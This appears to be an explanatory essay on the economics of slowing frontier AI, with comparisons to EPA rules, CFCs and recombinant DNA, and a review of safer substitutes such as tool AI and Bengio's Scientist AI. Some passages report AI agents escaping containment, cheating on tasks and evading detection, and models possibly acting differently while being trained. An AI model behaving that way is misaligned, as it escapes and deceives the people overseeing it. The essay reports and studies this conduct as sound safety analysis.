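Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules and reached no general conclusion about whether the EPA's cost forecasts are too high or too low. For 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied in ways the EPA had not expected. The EPA probably overestimated the cost per unit for four rules and underestimated it for two, at least for some of those affected. They could judge the total cost forecasts for only three rules, and found two too high and one about right. For CFCs, they found the EPA's higher estimate accurate at first but could not judge it after 1990, because governments had tightened the rule.

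Eleven of the 28 studies concerned a single programme, the control of acid rain, because American power plants publish unusually detailed data.

### Where the errors come from

The best-known source of error is that regulators fail to predict new, cheaper ways to comply. In the early 1970s, American officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. The farmers found ways to avoid this and destroyed three. Regulators miss such improvements partly because the law often requires them to identify a technology that already works. They base their estimate on the cost of that technology, but companies use it only if they can't find anything cheaper.

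Forecasters can also expect too much of new technology. In 2010 the EPA set US renewable fuel targets assuming that companies would soon make large amounts of cheap ethanol from grass and farm waste. They didn't, and the rule probably cost more than the agency had forecast.

Invention also takes time, so a warning of high costs may be accurate when a company makes it but wrong by the time the rule takes effect. Harrington and colleagues point out that companies sometimes get a rule postponed by warning of ruinous costs, then comply cheaply when it arrives. If regulators had imposed the rule immediately, the cost might have been close to the warning. This favours rules that governments announce early and enforce later, because they give companies both a reason to look for substitutes and the time to find them.

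A second source of error is the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Fraas and colleagues found baseline mistakes for eight of the 13 rules they studied, more than for any other cause, and failures to foresee inventions for six. The acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990, shows why the baseline matters. By early 1999 a permit to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide sold for about $150. Industry had warned of costs as high as $1,500 a ton, while the government's comparable forecast was about $250. Part of the fall in cost was unrelated to the rule, because deregulated railways were carrying low-sulphur coal to eastern power plants more cheaply, which would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway.

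Some forecasters also exaggerate on purpose. In 1974 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little told the chemical industry that banning vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC plastic, would eliminate 1.7–2.2 million jobs and cut national output by $65–90 billion, according to Resources, a magazine about environmental economics. Like DuPont's $8 billion figure, this estimate was for a rule that nobody adopted. The government instead set a strict limit on workers' exposure, which its own consultant expected to cost $1 billion and which actually cost $228–278 million.

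About thirty years later, a German industry federation hired the same firm to estimate the cost of the European Union's plan to register and test some 30,000 chemicals. Ackerman (2006), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs*, found that the firm's estimate of the direct costs was only slightly higher than everyone else's. But the firm put the indirect costs, such as lost productivity and delayed innovation, at about 650 times the direct ones. In studies by governments, academics and campaign groups, the highest ratio was about six. The firm had assumed that companies would never switch to safer chemicals. Ackerman was not a neutral party, since he had directed a rival study for the Nordic governments, but honest disagreement is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

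Regulators' own forecasts can include some of this exaggeration, because much of their data comes from the companies. Companies also complain loudly when an official estimate is too low, while hardly anyone objects when it is too high. Cost forecasts for public building projects are usually too low, but there too the error tends to favor the people who supply the forecast. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and bridges, is said to have understated costs on purpose to get approval, then asked for more money once construction had started.

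### Costs that practice doesn't reduce

Nearly all this evidence concerns compliance costs. Regulators' forecasts usually leave out slower innovation and discouraged investment, so researchers have had few predictions of these effects to check. Low compliance costs therefore give little reason to expect that the benefits lost through reduced innovation and investment will be small.

The cost of complying with a rule can also fall over time while the cost of going without a blocked product grows. Suppose a rule costs an industry $10 billion in its first year, and practice cuts that by a fifth every year. Over five years the industry pays about $34 billion, while a forecaster who ignored learning would expect $50 billion. Now suppose a five-year halt blocks a product that would have been worth $10 billion in its first year and a fifth more each year after that. People lose about $74 billion,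 and practice at complying with the halt doesn't reduce that loss.

A delay can still cost less than it seems to, depending on the technology. Developers may catch up afterwards, and another product may meet the need in the meantime, as insulin from pigs and cattle did while biologists worked under the recombinant DNA rules.

Forgone benefits are also harder to check afterwards. Hammitt could test the CFC forecasts because CFCs still had a market price while the limits tightened. A product that was never made because of a halt has no price, so people can go on exaggerating or dismissing its value. Claims about the cost of slowing AI have the same problem. In the European chemicals case, the firm's figures for direct costs were close to other estimates, and nearly all the overstatement was in the indirect costs, which were the hardest to verify.

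## What would slowing AI development cost, and who would pay?

People who want AI to develop more slowly disagree about what should slow down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking developers to pause for at least six months before training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. None of the leading companies paused. In 2025 the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI and the computing equipment it needs. Both proposals concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

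| What slows down | What people would lose | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training of larger models | Abilities that only the next models would have | Sale and use of existing models |
| Release of finished models | Early sales and early use | Training, and the developer's own use |
| Use in particular fields | Benefits in those fields | Everything else |

A halt in training would hurt least at first, because companies could keep selling their existing models, which many customers are still learning to use. The losses would come later, when the next generation was delayed. Delaying a release costs the developer sales immediately, but its own staff can use the model in the meantime. Limits on use can be much narrower. For example, a government could make hospitals wait while letting software companies go ahead.

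Most of these losses are forgone benefits rather than compliance costs.

### The claimed costs

In 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth until 2040. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had some reason to be optimistic. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) generously assumes that AI would bring growth of 10% a year, five times the American average.

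The American economy produces about $29 trillion a year. If a one-year delay postponed everything that AI would add to growth, the economy would be smaller by these amounts:

| What AI would add to yearly growth | Output lost in each later year |
|---|---|
| 0.6 points | $170 billion |
| 3.6 points | $1 trillion |
| 8 points (growth of 10% instead of 2%) | $2.3 trillion |

The loss would recur every year until the economy caught up. These figures overstate the loss from a halt in training alone, because existing models would still add something to the economy.

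Claims about medicine are larger still. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) writes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 5 million a month. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of those deaths. Amodei's company would profit from going faster, whereas Bostrom is best known for warning about the dangers of AI, so his argument is harder to attribute to self-interest. But 5 million is an upper limit on the lives lost per month of delay, reached only if AI would have ended nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived.

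A slowdown could also waste some of the money that companies have already committed. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors that they expected to spend about $500 billion between them that year, largely on data centres and chips. Some of this money is borrowed. Meta, for example, sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. If training halted, developers would still need data centres to run existing models, but any idle chips would quickly go out of date. If $100 billion of chips stay useful for five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes about $20 billion. Shareholders and lenders would bear that loss, and construction workers and suppliers would lose income if companies cancelled new projects.

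The last claimed harm is losing ground to China. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and American developers often make the same argument when they ask for lighter rules. Developers would benefit from lighter rules whether or not China was close behind. Officials worried about military power have a different interest, and the harm they fear would fall on the whole country.

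### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. The simplest version of his model needs only a few numbers.

American officials typically value the life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million. Spread over another 40 years, this is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes. Suppose an AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Using it for another year gives people an extra 10% of their consumption. The expected loss is 1% of a year of life worth six times their consumption, or 6% of their consumption. The gain is larger, so they should keep using it.

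As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and staying alive more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. On that assumption, people must become 55 times richer before a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. This takes 40 years at 10% growth, and by then there is a one in three chance that AI has killed everyone.

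Now suppose that wellbeing is 6 today and that no income could raise it above 7. If today's income counts as 1, the value of a year of life is then 7 times income, minus 1. It reaches 10 when income has risen by only 57% (7 × 1.57 − 1 ≈ 10). This takes four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction.

Changing the assumption about how much people care about getting richer cuts the time they should use the AI from 40 years to less than five. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and people should never use the AI under either assumption.

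By the same figures, a one-year delay that gives up 10% growth costs people a tenth of their consumption, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percentage points. If AI adds only 1% a year, the threshold falls below 0.2 points.

In a fuller version, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble taken when people adopt the AI, and calculates the largest risk they should accept:

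| How quickly extra money loses its value | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (wellbeing has a ceiling) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The medical benefit makes a very large difference in the lower rows. Extra income matters little to people who are already rich, but extra years of life keep more of their value and can be compared directly with the years a catastrophe would take away. On this model, the best argument against slowing AI is that people would die waiting for its cures, and lost income is a fairly weak one.

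Jones leaves out the main reason to wait, which is that the danger might fall in the meantime. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code that had hidden some cases where a pause was best.

### What a safer AI would be worth

Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head ($85,000). He counts only people alive today. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

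In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and spending could at most halve that chance. Spending a full year's national output would achieve half of the possible reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, and the best share averaged 8.1%. In about a third of the runs, the best amount was zero because the danger was very small or spending hardly reduced it.

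Even 1% of American output is about $290 billion a year. A delay is another way of spending money on safety, so these figures suggest that an expensive delay could be justified if it made AI safer. But nobody has measured how much extra money or time improves safety, and Jones used a wide range of guesses for this effect.

### Why Bostrom's answer is a short pause

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years more. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching gives a longer life on average whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so people should accept any risk below 97%.

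He then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers it to 18%, a gain of 2 points. But a person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. Launching today would have killed them anyway in a fifth of those cases, so they lose about 2 points by waiting. The gain and the loss are almost equal, and the best launch date is eight months away, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

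If the risk starts at 5%, the first year of research removes half a percentage point, and people should launch immediately. If it starts at 50%, the first year removes 5 points, and they should wait more than nine years.

The 1,400 years drive these results. With so much life at stake, almost nothing matters except reaching the launch alive. The table keeps the 20% risk and the research speed and changes one assumption at a time:

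| Assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic case | 8 months |
| People value each future year 3% less than the one before it | 2.6 years |
| A successful launch gives people 100 more years instead of 1,400 | 5.2 years |
| A successful launch gives people 60 more years | 10.8 years |

The figures for 100 and 60 years come from putting those lifespans into Bostrom's formula. Sixty more years would be a large gain by today's standards, yet a gain of that size makes waiting a decade worthwhile.

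Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. He says this leaves out other important considerations, and cites his 2003 paper showing that very long delays can be justified if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on a moral choice as well as on the medical forecast.

Haggstrom, a critic of Bostrom, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. He is 58 and expects the race to superintelligence to reduce his chance of reaching 65. In Bostrom's model, older people should usually prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. The two probably disagree about the size of the danger, which the model takes as given.

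In Bostrom's more detailed versions, the best plan is to move quickly until the technology exists and pause just before its full release. Researchers could then test the actual system, and he assumes they would make very fast progress for a few months. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause in most of his scenarios lasts between a few months and a little over a year. It is usually shorter when the technology is further away, because research has more time to lower the risk first.

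Another recent model has a similar result on timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a case in which the leading developer is 12 months ahead and pauses for 12 months to work on safety. The best time to start the pause is about nine months into the period of rapid progress, and a pause starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points. The reduction is that large only because the assumed danger is enormous. If a rule also limited the hazard in any single month to about 5%, no 12-month pause would satisfy it, whenever it started.

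If these models are right, a halt in training today would improve safety less than an equally long halt later. But a government that planned to pause only late in development would have to recognise the right moment and then stop when the technology was most valuable.

### Slowing the use of AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how quickly businesses should adopt a new technology. It doesn't consider extinction. In its model, the technology makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have harmful uses, and if it does, some industries that adopted it can't go back. Each year without a disaster makes people in the model more confident that there won't be one.

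They work through an example with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average and does damage worth one to five times the output of each industry that uses the technology. Half of those industries can't switch back. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage. Their example puts this year by year:

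| Growth with the new technology | First industry adopts | All industries have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | After about 18 years | After about 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | After about 9 years | After about 59 years |

Surprisingly, Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more powerful technology would do more damage in a disaster. A few years' delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. The abstract of the 2024 journal version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits the result to cases where the damage is large and proportional to productivity.

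The long delays also depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly from using it, they learn much less by waiting, and some early adoption would be worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman raise this possibility and suggest trying the technology in a few industries first.

Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too fast, because they would pay for only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a tax on use, or a temporary ban in the industries where the technology could do the most harm. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That could work for ordinary accidents, but nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupted the company responsible or killed everyone.

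### Acting alone and acting together

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to pass it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. If the winner chose a care level of 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

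A team scores 1 if it wins and 0 if there is a disaster. Its score when a rival wins safely depends on the teams' enmity, or how much they dislike each other. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it is half as bad.

When teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, each team's best choice of care is

importance of skill ÷ (number of teams × enmity),

up to a maximum of 1. If skill and care matter equally, the chance of disaster is as follows.

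| Teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, each chooses a care level of 0.5, wins half the time, and avoids disaster in half of those wins, so its average score is 0.25. If one team alone became perfectly careful, it would win only one race in eight, and its average score would fall to 0.125. The chance of disaster would fall only from 50% to 44%, because the less careful team would usually win. If both became perfectly careful, each would win half the time without disaster and average 0.5.

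A team therefore halves its score if it is careful alone and doubles it if both teams are careful. Neither team can get the better result without some assurance that the other will be careful too. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's skill. Under an agreement to share information, companies would need to disclose their safety measures without revealing who was ahead.

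In the model, the race is a single contest with one winner, which is an exaggeration. Customers today use AI systems from several companies, and a developer that falls behind can recover. But the leaders are close enough that the problem is real. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead amounted to "a small number of months". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public.

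*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader with a rival six months behind. If the leader pauses alone, the rival overtakes it after about 12 months, whether the period of rapid progress would otherwise have lasted 18 or 36 months. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that the rival takes 12 months to catch up. If real leads are shorter, a company could pause for much less time before being overtaken.

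When one company pauses alone, the public loses little, because customers can buy from a competitor, but it also gains little safety. An agreement that makes every company pause removes most of the loss to companies, because none of them falls behind the others. It also creates most of the loss to the public, which has to wait for the benefits. Such an agreement requires inspection, because any company or country that cheated could get a long way ahead.

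A joint freeze would suit whichever company had the best model when the freeze began, and the companies just behind it would have the most reason to object.

### Would a short delay really cost much?

Supporters of slowing AI say that a delay of six months or a year would only postpone most benefits, such as a cure for cancer or greater wealth, but people who die in the meantime would never receive them. If powerful AI would have prevented a tenth of all deaths, about 3 million more people would die during a six-month delay. The delay would still be worth accepting if it reduced the risk of extinction by even 0.05 percentage points, since 0.05% of 8 billion people is 4 million.

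Bostrom also worries that a halt could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Chips would keep improving, so progress could jump when the halt ended, leaving people less time to adapt. A halt might also become permanent, though the record on this is mixed. Biologists ended their pause on recombinant DNA after about seven months, but the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land lasted more than fifty years, long after engineers had found ways to make the flights quieter.

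Supporters also point out that the immediate losses would fall on a few very rich companies. This is partly true, although pension funds own shares in those companies and some of the money behind the data centres is borrowed. But a few large losers make a rule harder to pass, as Wilson's theory predicts.

Opinion polls suggest that Americans would accept slower progress. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on keeping the United States ahead in technology and had no obvious reason to want this answer. The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that 64% of Americans thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe,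 or ever, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for the majority view, so its poll deserves more caution.

Neither question described what people might lose from a delay. Someone who supports safety rules "even if" AI develops more slowly may change their mind if the delay means a smaller pension or a later cancer drug. Broad public support is also often too weak to overcome organised opposition, because few voters choose a candidate on this issue. Still, the polls show that politicians who wanted to slow AI would probably not face strong public opposition at first.

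### Comparison with CFCs, Apollo and recombinant DNA

| | CFCs | Apollo quarantine | Recombinant DNA | Slowing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $21–40 billion for the US over many decades | At most about $50 million | Two or three years of research at most | Perhaps $170 billion to $2.3 trillion a year for the US after a one-year delay, plus any lives lost |
| Who pays | Producers, then customers through slightly higher prices | Taxpayers | Researchers and future patients | Developers and investors first, then everyone who would have benefited |
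| Rivals | European producers, until the treaty bound them | The Soviet space programme | Other laboratories, which also complied | Several close competitors, in more than one country |
| Cost over time | Fell as companies found substitutes | Ended after three missions | Fell as NIH relaxed the rules | Probably rises during a halt |

Slowing AI would cost far more than any of the other precautions, but it could still be cheap relative to the harm it might prevent. Suppose a one-year delay costs Americans $1 trillion a year for 20 years, or $20 trillion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The delay would then be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of losing all of them by about 0.6 percentage points. The ozone treaty easily passed this kind of test, but scientists had estimated how many skin cancers it would prevent.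 Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a year's delay would reduce the danger from AI, so people who agree on every cost can still disagree about whether to delay.

DuPont is the closest parallel to today's AI developers, but it had substitutes to sell, and CFCs were only about 2% of its revenue. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI depend almost entirely on their models. Google and Microsoft have other businesses and could survive a halt more easily, but they have invested the most in data centres.

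Apollo is a discouraging precedent for slowing down while competing with rivals, because nobody formally proposed delaying the landing for the sake of the quarantine while the Soviet Union was in the race. The biologists' pause is little help either, since it held in a small field where everyone stopped at once. The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members is more promising. Countries might restrict trade in AI chips in a similar way, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, but it would be harder to stop people from copying software across borders.

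The cost of halting AI training would probably grow the longer the halt lasted, because the models that companies might have built would become more valuable each month. The CFC and recombinant DNA rules let most of the work continue more safely, so people could find ways to lower the cost. A requirement to test models before release would be more like those rules, because developers could learn to run the tests faster and more cheaply.

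## Is there a substitute for the riskiest AI systems?

People would lose much less by giving up the riskiest AI systems if a safer product provided most of frontier AI's benefits. The CFC replacements that succeeded did most of the old chemical's job at a price customers could bear, greatly reduced the damage to ozone, and gave existing producers something to sell. A safer kind of AI would probably need to meet similar conditions.

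The hazard that a substitute must remove is less obvious for AI than it was for CFCs. Most of the proposals target *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without asking a person to approve each step. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, calls them the central threat in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and joined in cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

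### Specialised systems

One option is to build AI that does a single job very well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It compares the protein with related proteins in other species, because two building blocks that tend to change together are often close together in the folded protein. Its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had already determined, and it has since predicted more than 200 million. It can't send an email or run a program, so it can't do what Bengio fears from agents.

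Systems like this could preserve some of the medical benefits that slowing AI seems to put at risk. But knowing a protein's shape shortens only one step in finding a drug, and most of the time and money go into later steps, such as trials on patients. Specialised systems work best where there are many reliable examples to learn from. A company that wanted help with a hundred different office tasks might need either a hundred specialised systems or one general model.

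A specialised system can also be dangerous in its own field. In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that its researchers had changed a drug-finding model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours the model generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

Google is well placed to sell specialised systems because its sister company Isomorphic Labs already uses AlphaFold's successors to design drugs. A rule that favoured specialised systems would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI much more than Google, because they depend on general models.

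### Tools that answer but don't act

Another proposal is to build AI that has general ability but does not act on its own. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this "tool" AI and compared it to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver then decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the same route and then drive the car.

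Aguirre (2023) proposed stopping short of AI that is smarter than people, general and autonomous. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of these three properties on the website Keep the Future Human. By this definition, an AI system with only one or two of them is a tool that people can control:

| System | Acts independently | Works across many subjects | Highly capable |
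|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes |
| Driverless car | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 answering questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| What Aguirre would not build | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre wants people to keep AI's benefits. The *Engineering the future* chapter of *Keep the Future Human* recommends building many other kinds of AI and the institutions to manage them. To push companies in that direction, he would limit the computing power they may use and make them strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties. Companies that built more limited systems would have some protection from that liability.

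Companies already sell tools of this kind. A chatbot that only answers questions fits the definition, and hundreds of millions of people use one. It is unclear whether buyers would settle for such a chatbot and whether it would stay a tool.

### Why buyers prefer systems that act

The best-known case against tool AI is the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen argues that people want results more than advice, so they will pay more for a system that acts. Requiring a person to approve every step also slows the work down. If an AI takes one minute to do a task and a person takes nine minutes to check it, making the AI ten times faster would cut the total from 10 minutes to 9.1, while removing the check would cut it to one minute.

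The human check may also lose its value as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. An agent could choose only to answer questions, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. Agents can also decide what to learn next, which experiment to run and how long to think about a question.

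Sales in 2026 support the claim about buyers. In February, Anthropic reported that its programming agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its general release. That was about 18% of the company's total. The figure understates the demand for agents, because other companies build their own agents on Anthropic's models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that developers make AI more agentic because their users want it.

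The evidence is mixed on Branwen's view that learning by doing makes AI systems more intelligent. Some computer scientists reply that a language model gets most of its ability from predicting a fixed collection of text, which involves no action. But since 2024, developers have made models much better at mathematics and programming by rewarding them for successful attempts, which fits Branwen's view.

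Branwen did not claim that agents would win under all conditions, and he expected regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow their adoption. There are signs of this. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), the head of AI research at KPMG Canada describes a widening gap between how much companies use AI and how much they trust it. Large insurers have also been reluctant to cover losses from AI.

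### Turning a tool into an agent

If a law allowed only systems that answer questions, a programmer could still write a short program that prompts the system for the best next step towards a goal, carries out the answer, sends back the result and repeats. The program itself would not need to be intelligent. Within weeks of OpenAI opening access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020, users were connecting it to a computer's command line, where its output could run as commands.

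CFC substitutes had no such weakness, because nobody could turn a refrigerator's HFC-134a back into a CFC by adding a few lines of code.

A tool might also recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* supposes that someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing its owner has, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could suggest this without any wish for freedom if it accurately predicted what would work.

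### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, tries to address these problems through the way the system learns. Bengio and colleagues first set it out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that a system is an agent only if it has intelligence, goals and means of acting. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

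*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a proposed substitute. The main part of the system is the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

Ordinary language models learn by continuing text that people wrote, so they may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. The Predictor would learn from text that another program had rewritten to separate facts from claims. If Anna posts that a drug works, the program would record "Anna wrote that the drug works", which is certainly true, and list "the drug works" as a separate claim whose truth the Predictor must estimate.

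Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and then ten people post that it works. If there is an 80% chance of seeing all ten posts when the drug works, and a 40% chance when it doesn't, because the maker pays for praise, the chance that it works rises to 67%. A system that only imitated the posts would nearly always write that the drug works.

Developers must also avoid rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast makes depositors panic and cause the failure. If trainers scored the forecast against later events, they would reward the Predictor for a failure it had caused, and more training might teach it to cause others. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train it only on a fixed set of data, which the training run can't affect. Developers could include later events as ordinary records in the data for a new training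 run. The Predictor would miss some of the learning by doing that Branwen thinks makes agents smarter.

Where a job requires action, separate software would propose the action and the Predictor would check it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of software that proposes installing a patch. The guardrail compares the odds of a specified harm with and without the action, and blocks the action if it would raise the odds too much. If the patch would raise the chance of a serious outage from one in 1,000 to one in 200, the odds would be about five times higher, and a guardrail that allowed no more than a doubling would block it.

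Small increases in risk can still add up, even when each is acceptable on its own. Fifty actions that each raise the odds of disaster by 10% would together multiply them by about 117, turning a one in a million chance into roughly one in 8,500. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so their framework includes a second limit, set by the designer, on the total added risk. They leave some ways of staying within it, such as keeping a running total, to later work.

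A guardrail also answers part of Branwen's argument, because a machine can check an action much faster than a person. But the system behind the guardrail is still an agent, so this version of Scientist AI is more a safeguard against dangerous actions than a substitute for agents.

### The safety argument and its gaps

Training starts from random settings, so it might accidentally produce a Predictor that underestimates danger in just the way that lets a disaster happen. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on that chance:

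chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ dangerous share × concentration factor.

One way to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is to sort all possible Predictors into groups with similar training scores. The dangerous share is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and the concentration factor is the most that training could multiply that fraction. The chance is at most the product of the two. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

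The proof's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect the dangerous share of Predictors to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

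They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors often share a cause. If the Predictor wrongly treated a certain kind of flattery as harmless, it might misjudge all 10,000 messages. A 1% chance of that error would mean about a 1% chance of the harm. If gaps in the data caused the error, a perfectly trained Predictor would make it too, and the theorem measures safety against that ideal, not the real world.

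Nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many versions and searching for dangerous ones, which could show that the share of dangerous versions is too high but couldn't prove that it is low. Their argument covers only a Predictor that develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor. They also describe what the program that separates facts from claims must do, but they don't provide one.

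### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The non-profit started with C$40 million from donors and had about 40 staff by July 2026. That month the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing power to train and test parts of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026).

In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero much more, up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports plans for a Berlin office and for dedicated computing in Canada. Even the full sum, about US$215 million, is less than 0.05% of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together expected to spend in 2026.

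LawZero had published no test of a working Scientist AI by late November 2026. The research it listed consisted of papers explaining the design and one experiment on existing language models. In that experiment, researchers used one of two methods to disturb a model's internal signals while it read one sentence of a text, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models from three families could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of the two methods mainly during training, so a model might work out when it is being trained and behave differently then. This is a reason to worry about ordinary models, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

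According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Patriquin reports that LawZero had not settled on a product to sell. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, mentioned working with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and perhaps one day offering an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

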